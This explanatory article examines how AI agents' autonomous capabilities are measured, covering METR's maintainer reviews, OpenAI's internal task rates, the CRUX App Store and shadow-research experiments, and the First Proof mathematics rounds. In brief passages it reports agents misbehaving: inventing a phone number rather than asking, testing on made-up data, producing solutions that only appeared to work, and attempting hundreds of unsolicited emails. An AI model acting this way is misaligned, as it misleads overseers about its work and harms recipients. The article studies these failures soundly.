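METR has compared test results with human judgement twice. In the first study, from August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. In 38% of its runs, the agent passed the tests that came with the developers' solutions, without having seen them. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could have used none of the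 15 without changes.

All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the original task had taken. The agent had therefore done much of the work, so it would be misleading to score the submissions as complete successes, as a benchmark would, or as complete failures, as a strict reviewer would.

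Four submissions from an old model prove little, but METR's second study, from March 2026, was much larger. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 had passed its tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI, and mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

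The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so some of their rejections must reflect differences of opinion. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even then, maintainers would have turned down about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

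The models had only one attempt at each task. A human contributor whose change is rejected usually reads the maintainer's comments and tries again, and an agent could often do the same, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. But the result does show that a score of 60% on this benchmark doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's problems without further help.

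### How often do OpenAI's agents finish the work that researchers give them?

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and each has a known solution. OpenAI has also measured how agents do on the daily work of its own researchers, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

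| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula for time horizons can roughly convert these rates into 50% horizons. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands, the horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Faisal reported around 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's own tasks, about 18 times the October figure. The calculation is crude, since it fits a curve to two points and OpenAI estimated both rates, but it suggests a gap much closer to Naam's factor of 33 than to the factor of two or three that Greenblatt had expected.

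The type of task mattered even more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. (Inference is running a finished model, and serving is making it available to users.)

Someone who monitors a training run mostly watches measurements and reports when one looks wrong. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, stay fast and handle many requests at once. Greenblatt had named such concurrent systems as a weak point for agents, and vinext's login flaw was a concurrency bug. But the published figures don't give task lengths separately for the two kinds of work, so the serving tasks may also have been longer.

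Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, note that companies have used agents productively to make AI systems more efficient because efficiency is easy to verify. The speed of serving code is also easy to measure, but the 25% result doesn't contradict their point, because writing code that has to be fast, correct and compatible with everything around it is a broader job than making one piece of code faster.

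Such a wide spread also makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher gives agents only these two kinds of task. If a fifth are monitoring tasks, the agents succeed on about 36%, and if four fifths are, about 68%. The average nearly doubles although the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign between March and October, so the rise in the table isn't a reliable measure of progress. The rise could even understate progress if researchers now trust agents with harder work.

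News reports distorted the results further. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports in its summary that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI measured success without human intervention, so the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher answered a question or corrected a mistake. Those tasks don't count as autonomous successes, but the agent may still have saved the researcher most of a day.

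### Can an agent get an app into the App Store?

Publishing software involves forms, accounts and reviewers, which programming benchmarks usually don't cover. Kapoor and colleagues tested this part of the job in the first experiment of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), their project to run regular open-world evaluations. They asked for a simple app because they wanted to see whether the agent could get it through Apple's submission process.

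The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had full control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts for email, GitHub and Apple's developer programme. The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 on preparation, then ran two rehearsals that stopped before contacting Apple.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes and $25 to write a breathing exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. In the meantime, the agent spent about $975 checking whether a decision had arrived.

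Most of that bill resulted from the researchers' decision to have the agent check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. At first the checks cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without being told to, the agent began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, and the cost fell to $3 an hour.

People intervened five times, for these reasons:

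- Apple prevents software from approving its two-factor login requests.
- Somebody had to log in to the Apple developer account.
- OpenClaw crashed and needed a restart.
- Apple's rules required a person to approve the app's release.
- The agent couldn't find login details that it had already received.

Kapoor and colleagues count only the last against the agent. When the agent asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the earlier details. The agent then found a stored access key that let it check on the app without logging in.

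The agent made another mistake, which the researchers found only later in its logs. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to guess. Counting interventions can therefore make an agent look more autonomous when it invents an answer instead of asking for one it needs.

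Apple's reviewers accepted the number, a sound switch that does nothing, and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so their approval was a weak test of quality. Because they raised no objections, the experiment couldn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, which is often the slowest part of the process.

Still, the agent did nearly everything that Apple allows software to do. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published, because a spammer could set up the accounts and harness once and then submit many apps for perhaps $25 each.

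### What happens when nobody can say what success looks like?

The App Store either accepts or rejects an app. Research often has no such end point, because part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the second CRUX experiment, which examined this kind of research.

They called their method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a good research paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors later grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't have learned the findings in training and can't look them up online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

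The researchers used two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was set up for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access.

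Both graders rejected the agents' papers. On a scale from one to six, the paper on personas got a two and the other got a one.

The agents handled almost all of the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

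The agents lacked judgement about which ideas to pursue and for how long. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, who found the agents' ideas reasonable. But the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small tests, often on data they had made up or picked by hand. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

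The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

This qualifies the case for automatic checking, because some checks give an agent less guidance than others. When a compiler test fails, the agent can use the failing program to start looking for the bug. After a verdict of "weak reject", it has a reason to change course but still has to work out which experiment to run next. We also can't be sure the AI reviewer was a good checker, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

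The agents' instructions included the conference's nine-page limit, which a simple program could have checked, but both papers ran onto a tenth page.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate AI research, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. Their team repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures can't be due only to Claude or OpenClaw.

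These agents couldn't produce an acceptable conference paper, yet within four months AI had settled the invariant subspace problem. Much of the contrast is probably because a solution to the mathematical problem is easy to check, but the models that solved it were also newer, so progress since the summer may explain some of it.

Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to explain why uneven ability matters. If agents speed up a share f of a project by a factor of s and leave the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

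1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose engineering takes half the time in a research project, and agents do the engineering 100 times faster. The project then finishes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If engineering takes 90% of the time, the project finishes about nine times as fast. How much agents speed up research therefore depends heavily on how much of the research is work they can already do.

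### Can agents run a shop or do office work?

An agent that runs a shop has to deal with customers, some of whom may try to cheat it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have had Claude run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office since June 2025. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, but lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts.

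A second phase with newer models went better, and Anthropic reported a profit every week. But staff at *The Wall Street Journal*, who had been invited to test the agent, talked it into giving everything away. Ordinary sales figures wouldn't have revealed that weakness, since most customers don't try hard to get things for free. Andon Labs has since given another Claude agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where its duties include hiring people.

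Office work falls somewhere between running a shop and programming. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave agents three pieces of Ho's own work: rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with 40 parameters, writing an article in Epoch's style, and moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. The main obstacles were formatting errors and invented facts. The last task requires the agent to operate websites by sight, and METR found that agents have far shorter time horizons at this than at programming, even though the task sounds like the easiest of the three.

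People have also built benchmarks of office work, but the grading can change what they measure. For example, OpenAI designed GDPval for experts to grade by hand, but most published results come from a version that a language model grades. A language model can grade thousands of reports cheaply, but it may overlook the kind of mistake that would make a client send a report back.

Human guidance can make a large difference on such open-ended work. In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, and several colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents produced solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and the network could carry out calculations it had never seen in training. The agent evidently had the technical skill but needed somebody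 to reject the false solutions.

### When do tests make agents look worse than they are?

All these results could understate what agents can do. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks often understate ability too, for some of the same reasons.

Money is one of them. Testing one model on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost half a million dollars if the evaluator spent as much on each task as the App Store experiment cost. Evaluators usually allow far less. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the tenth who used the most each used at least $23,000 a day. A larger budget doesn't always help, though. Both agents in the research experiment finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see the balance and had been told to use it.

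Obstacles in the setting can also hide an agent's skill. A fully automatic test would have ended at Apple's first two-factor request and recorded a failure. CAPTCHAs, limits on how often a program may contact a website, and a model's refusal to do something its developer's policy forbids can have the same effect. When one agent is running, a person can clear such an obstacle in a minute, but nobody can do this for hundreds of tasks each time a new model comes out.

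A weak harness can have the same effect. The bug in OpenClaw affected Anthropic's reasoning models. Without the repair, Kirgis and colleagues' results would have reflected the bug as well as the model.

Finally, the tests may be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a public project to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this when it had maintainers review the 31 changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of those tasks. Mistakes in the agents' favour therefore seem to have been much more common on SWE-bench Verified than mistakes against them, although people had already removed many unfair tests from that benchmark.

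Training on similar tasks, by contrast, raises scores. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also used for reinforcement learning. Even if the test questions stay secret, a model may have practised on thousands of very similar ones. Overstated scores matter more to a manager deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, while understated scores matter more to a government that wants early warning of what agents will soon be able to do.

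### Which gaps are closing?

Better models will remove some of these failures but not others:

| Failure | Main cause | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a two-factor request | Apple's security rules | A change in the rules |
| Crash during the App Store run | The harness | More reliable software |
| Lost login details | The agent's record-keeping | A better model, or better memory in the harness |
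| Invented phone number | The agent's choice, perhaps encouraged by the scoring | A better model, or instructions that reward asking |
| Working code that maintainers reject | Code quality, and no chance to revise | A better model, or a round of feedback |
| Promising research ideas dropped too early | Judgement | Unclear; a second model and harness did no better |

Apple's block is meant to keep software out, so it won't disappear as models improve, and Apple may well tighten it if agents begin to flood the store. Harness problems are usually the quickest to fix, often taking a programmer only an afternoon.

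The gap in ordinary research engineering is closing fast. If the rough horizons calculated from OpenAI's figures are right, they doubled about every five months between March and October. Kinniment and colleagues also say the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The evidence on code quality is less clear. In METR's second study, the models' scores on the automatic tests rose about ten percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers accepted their changes, which would mean the gap was widening. But the margin of error was large, and the difference shrank to about four points when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. The reasons for rejection had also become less serious. Maintainers accepted not many more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of the changes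 they rejected from Claude 4 Opus worked and were just badly written. The study included no models from 2026.

The evidence on research judgement covers only two questions and models from the middle of 2026, so there is no trend to report yet. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more shadow evaluations with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their method is well suited to being repeated, because researchers are always finishing papers that no model has seen.

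## What evidence does a claim of autonomous capability need?

Readers disagreed sharply about the C compiler and Cursor's browser, partly because they were judging different claims. Kapoor and colleagues find both projects very impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but less impressive as evidence that agents can write software people could use. Neither announcement made clear enough which of these claims it was about.

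A demonstration project can support claims of four strengths:

| Claim | For the C compiler | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents did it once | They wrote a C compiler that can build Linux | A product that outsiders can inspect, and a record of what people did |
| Agents can do it again | They would usually succeed if Carlini repeated the project | Repeated runs, with the failures counted |
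| Agents can do tasks of this kind | They could write most large programs that have a standard and good tests | Many such tasks, chosen by somebody other than the developer |
| Agents can do unfamiliar work | They could carry out software projects that have neither | Tasks without the features that made the showcase easier |

One success establishes the weakest claim, that an agent can do the task, even if the agent recognised that it was being tested. Knowing about a test may change how an agent behaves, but a finished app still shows that the agent can build one.

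To claim that agents can do it again, a developer needs several runs. If an agent succeeds in all n of them, the lowest success rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If every run succeeds, the lower 95% confidence bound on the success rate is 5% for one run, 37% for three, 74% for ten and 95% for 59. Writing and submitting a simple iPhone app cost $25, so 59 attempts would cost about $1,500. The same number of attempts at a C compiler would cost nearly $1.2 million. Developers can therefore show reliability cheaply on small tasks, but seldom on the large ones that make the best demonstrations.

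Repeating one task doesn't show how an agent would do on others. Supporting a claim about a kind of task requires defining the kind, drawing tasks from it without knowing which ones suit the agent, and reporting the share the agent completes.

Claims about unfamiliar work are the hardest to test, because work can be unfamiliar in several ways. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored as high as 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Although the games were unfamiliar, an agent can make a move and see what happens. The research questions in the shadow evaluations were also new, but the agents had no such simple way to tell whether an idea was working, and the graders rejected both papers.

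A developer who claims that agents can handle unfamiliar work should say what is unfamiliar about it. One way to test the claim is to change a showcase task one property at a time. For example, agents could write the C compiler again without GCC as an oracle, or write a compiler for a language invented after the model's training ended.

### Dreyfus's first-step fallacy

People often jump from the weakest of these claims to the strongest. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy, a term from the early machine translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the assumption that researchers have been on one continuous path towards AI since the earliest programs, so even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer,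 compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards landing on the moon.

The fallacy is assuming that the remaining work is more of the same. The monkey is closer to the moon, and a taller tree would bring it closer still, but the rest of the journey needs a rocket, and climbing trees doesn't help build one.

Dreyfus thought AI researchers had made this mistake repeatedly. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes an early article in which he described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" and saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving.

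Some of the problems left after the C compiler project, such as the arithmetic errors that Codex repaired for Regehr, turned out to be like those already solved. Deciding which program a company needs may be a different kind of problem. The compiler project can't show whether it is, because Carlini had already decided what to build.

However, a bad argument for continued progress doesn't show that progress will stop. Dreyfus's critics thought he was too ready to declare things impossible. Papert mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robot arms have since done so. More recently, GPT-5's ten "solutions" to Erdős problems in October 2025 were only old papers, yet AI settled the invariant subspace problem 14 months later. Anyone who predicted this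 from the October announcement was right for a poor reason. Results on a series of steadily less favourable tasks would have been a much better basis for the prediction, since each would have tested whether progress continued as conditions became less favourable.

### When is a favourable demonstration good evidence?

A demonstration on a task that suits agents can still refute the claim that they can't do something at all. Before 2026, people could reasonably doubt that agents could keep a program of 100,000 lines coherent. The C compiler settled that question. But the refutation holds only if the agents did the part that was in doubt, and Carlini reorganised their work when all of them were stuck.

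Favourable demonstrations can also serve as early warnings. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI spreads through society more slowly than its abilities improve, so institutions that learn early what agents can do have some time to prepare. This argument is strongest when the people whose use of agents causes concern can choose their own tasks. A spammer only needs an agent that can get some simple app past Apple's reviewers. Even if one attempt in ten succeeded, each published app would cost about $250. An employer has less choice, because the work that comes in includes tasks that don't suit agents, so the same demonstration is better evidence about spam than about jobs.

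Developers can measure progress by giving the same favourable task to successive models, as Carlini did with the compiler, provided that the harness stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Anyone who changed the model and the harness together could easily mistake a gap of that size for progress in the model.

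A public task may also become easier over time, as solutions to it enter the training data. Anthropic has published the source code of Claude's compiler, so a later model that writes a compiler may have learned from that code.

### First Proof: problems set by outsiders

The First Proof project avoids this difficulty by giving AI systems new problems each time, which mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round. In early February, the organisers published ten questions whose proofs took about five pages or less and had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later, so nobody could look them up or change them in the meantime. Anyone could enter, with any model and full internet access. The organisers asked for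 complete transcripts but didn't enforce any rules or grade the entries.

The organisers also tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on the questions. Only two of the ten problems got correct proofs, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

OpenAI entered a model still in training. It first thought that six of the model's ten proofs were probably right, then withdrew one after reading the official commentary. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying approaches that had looked fruitful, asked the model to clarify proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI concedes that this was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Five correct proofs would still be a strong result, but they wouldn't show what the model could have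 done alone or in a single attempt.

Among them, the entrants solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The organisers found some proofs nearly impossible to check, and in some cases couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done. They therefore ran the next two rounds themselves:

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
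|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The entrants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Human help during the run | Some, and nobody checked how much | None | None |
| Who judged the proofs | Mathematicians in an open discussion | About 30 referees, working blind | 30 referees, working blind |
| OpenAI's model | Probably 5 | 5 | 7 |
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | Did not enter | 7 | 9 |

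Under the new rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system ran on a fresh rented computer, received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without further contact. The organisers accepted only models that anyone could use and turned down offers to test companies' internal ones. Two or three specialists refereed each proof, knowing its source only by a random animal name.

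The October round also penalised wrong answers, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem blank than by getting it wrong. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The scoring in the App Store experiment, by contrast, may have encouraged the agent to guess. First Proof (2026) reports that a system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, made major errors in every proof.

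ProofCouncil's nine successes on ten problems are evidence about a kind of task, which a single showcase cannot provide. But ten problems is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, the true success rate could be from about 56% to nearly 100%, and for OpenAI's seven out of ten it could be from 35% to 93%. Luck could therefore explain the gap between the two, as well as the improvement since June, when the problems were different.

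First Proof's choice of problems made the test harder for AI, whereas the choice of a showcase task usually makes success easier. Before the June round, the organisers tried candidate problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten final problems. Even so, First Proof covers only the last stage of research, proving a statement that somebody has already formulated. The organisers say they don't yet know how to test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful new definitions.

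### What should developers settle before a run?

A report on a demonstration should state its target, so that readers don't judge it by the wrong standard. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) suggests a useful form for a capability claim: AI tools can do some tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some level of human supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. A developer can then replace each "some" with a fact. For the compiler, the claim might read: "Claude Opus 4.6 agents once wrote a C compiler that builds Linux but that nobody should rely on. This took just under $20,000 in model use and a researcher who wrote tests and redesigned the harness."

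**Fixing the task in advance** keeps a developer from picking whichever task the agents completed, or from redefining success afterwards, as Lin did with "from scratch". Having outsiders choose the task is better still. First Proof's contributors choose problems by hand, while *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers. For the June round, First Proof's contributors also had to write down beforehand how difficult and how new their solutions were. Their estimates of the work ranged from several days to four or five months. These records also make it harder for critics to call a problem easy only after an AI has solved it.

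Without the **number of attempts**, readers can't tell a capable agent from a persistent developer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in October 2026 OpenAI released 372 groups of mathematical results from about 4,000 problems its model had attempted, a rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which would make the rate about 6%. If only results with a complete computer-checked proof count, the rate is about 4%. All three rates are remarkable for open problems, but far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

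### What should they record during it?

A **record of interventions** keeps readers from crediting the agents with human work. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to document when, why and how people stepped in. A bare count isn't enough, since approving a login request and suggesting a proof strategy would each count as one intervention. Developers also need to look for times when an agent should have asked for help and didn't. Kapoor and colleagues suggest having a second agent monitor the first, which might have caught the invented phone number in time. In a similar case from another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

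A report should describe the **human preparation**, including the harness, the instructions, the tests that people wrote and any earlier runs. Otherwise, readers may mistake the resources used in the last step for those used in the whole project. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs, which uncovered many faults in their own set-up. But a developer who rehearses the full task until it works is selecting a successful run from several attempts. The App Store researchers avoided this because their two rehearsals stopped before the agent dealt with Apple, which was the part they wanted to test.

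**Cost** matters because a larger budget can make an agent look better. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, which runs Astra alongside other models, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. Costs should also include failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each of OpenAI's 372 results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the true cost per result is nearly eleven times higher.

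### How can other people check the result?

**Held-out tests** show whether a program works or merely passes the tests that the agent could see, as Csmith's random programs did for Claude's compiler. Someone other than the agent should write these tests so that they don't repeat its misreadings of the task. Computer-checked proofs also need independent judgement. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of ten proofs that OpenAI released in August. Google DeepMind's agent resolved the formal versions of some Erdős problems, but two of those problems are still open.

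**Contamination checks** guard against mistaking a remembered or retrieved answer for a new one. They are hard even for specialists. The organisers of First Proof's first round searched for existing answers and still missed some. Martin Hairer, who set the first question, had once posted a rough sketch of the proof, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as though it were complete. The two questions that the public models answered correctly were also closely related to existing work in the literature. One was a variant of a 2024 theorem, and the main idea in the AI's answer to the other appeared in an older paper.

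In the June round, Richard Schwartz set a variant of his own published result on how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Several solutions reused his terminology and even the letters labelling his diagrams, but never cited him. Adapting a proof this way takes skill, and Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do it fairly quickly, but that the problem might take years without that proof.

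Repeated runs keep readers from mistaking luck for reliability. A developer who can afford only one run can still state how uncertain the result is and what the test can't measure. METR, for example, reports confidence intervals and warns about the limits of its measurements for time horizons above 16 hours.

**Published logs** let outsiders check the developer's account of a run. A long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, more than any team can read closely, so Kapoor and colleagues released their logs in the hope that others would find what they had missed. First Proof also publishes its logs and the referees' reports. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, which makes it difficult to judge how much guidance the model had on the rest.

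**Results in use** show whether a program works under conditions nobody thought to test. In February 2026, an OpenAI employee had an agent work for 25 hours on a design tool, and it produced 35,000 lines of code. Kapoor and colleagues note that the published account contains little analysis of what the finished tool can and can't do. A few weeks of use by working designers would have been more informative than the running time or the line count.

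### Which claims do the five projects support?

| Evidence | C compiler | Cursor browser | Bun rewrite | MirrorCode | iOS app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target | A Linux kernel that boots | Unclear | Same behaviour as the old program | Same output as the original | Publication in the App Store |
| Task fixed in advance | Yes, by Anthropic | No end point | Yes, by the existing tests | Yes, by Epoch AI and METR | Yes, by the researchers |
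| Number of attempts | Not reported | Several failures, not counted | One, after a small trial | All counted | One, after two rehearsals |
| Interventions | Described, not counted | No steering during the run; later fixes unclear | Described, not counted | None | Five, each explained |
| Human preparation | Described, without hours | Described, without hours | Three hours on a guide, years on the tests | Harness published | Eight hours and $50 |
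| Held-out or independent tests | Only outsiders', later | Only outsiders', later | Only users' experience, later | Yes, about a third of all tests | Apple's review, which missed faults |
| Contamination check | No internet access, but no check for remembered code | None reported | Not relevant; agents had the original | Memorisation screen and private programs | None reported |
| Repeated runs | None reported | No success rate | None | Three per task on the leaderboard | None |
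| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not published | About $165,000 | $251 for gotree | About $1,000 |
| Published record | Code and its history | Code and its history | Code, its history and a detailed account | Harness and 22 of the 25 programs | Full logs |
| Results in use | None | None | Millions of devices, with known regressions | None | App is live, but no data on its users |
| **Strongest claim** | Agents did it once, with help when stuck | Agents did it once, for simple pages | Agents did it once, and the result held up | Agents can do many tasks of this kind | Agents did it once, almost alone |

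The iOS app is much better documented than the browser, but each project supports only the claim that agents did it once. Good documentation makes people surer of what happened, but it isn't evidence about tasks that nobody tried.

The Bun rewrite comes closest to supporting a stronger claim, because GitHub and Microsoft have also used agents to move working software to Rust. If other companies reported the rewrites they abandoned, readers could estimate how often such projects succeed.

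Epoch AI can make a broader claim with MirrorCode because it tested 25 programs and counted the failures. But the claim covers only programs whose exact output an agent can compare with the original's. None of the five projects supports a claim about unfamiliar work.

A developer with $200,000 to spend would learn more by having agents write ten different programs of similar size, chosen by outsiders, than by having them write the C compiler ten more times. METR found with GPT-5 that success can depend heavily on the task, so an agent that has written one C compiler may well do so again and still fail at most other large programs. First Proof already spreads its attempts across tasks, giving each system one try at each of ten problems.
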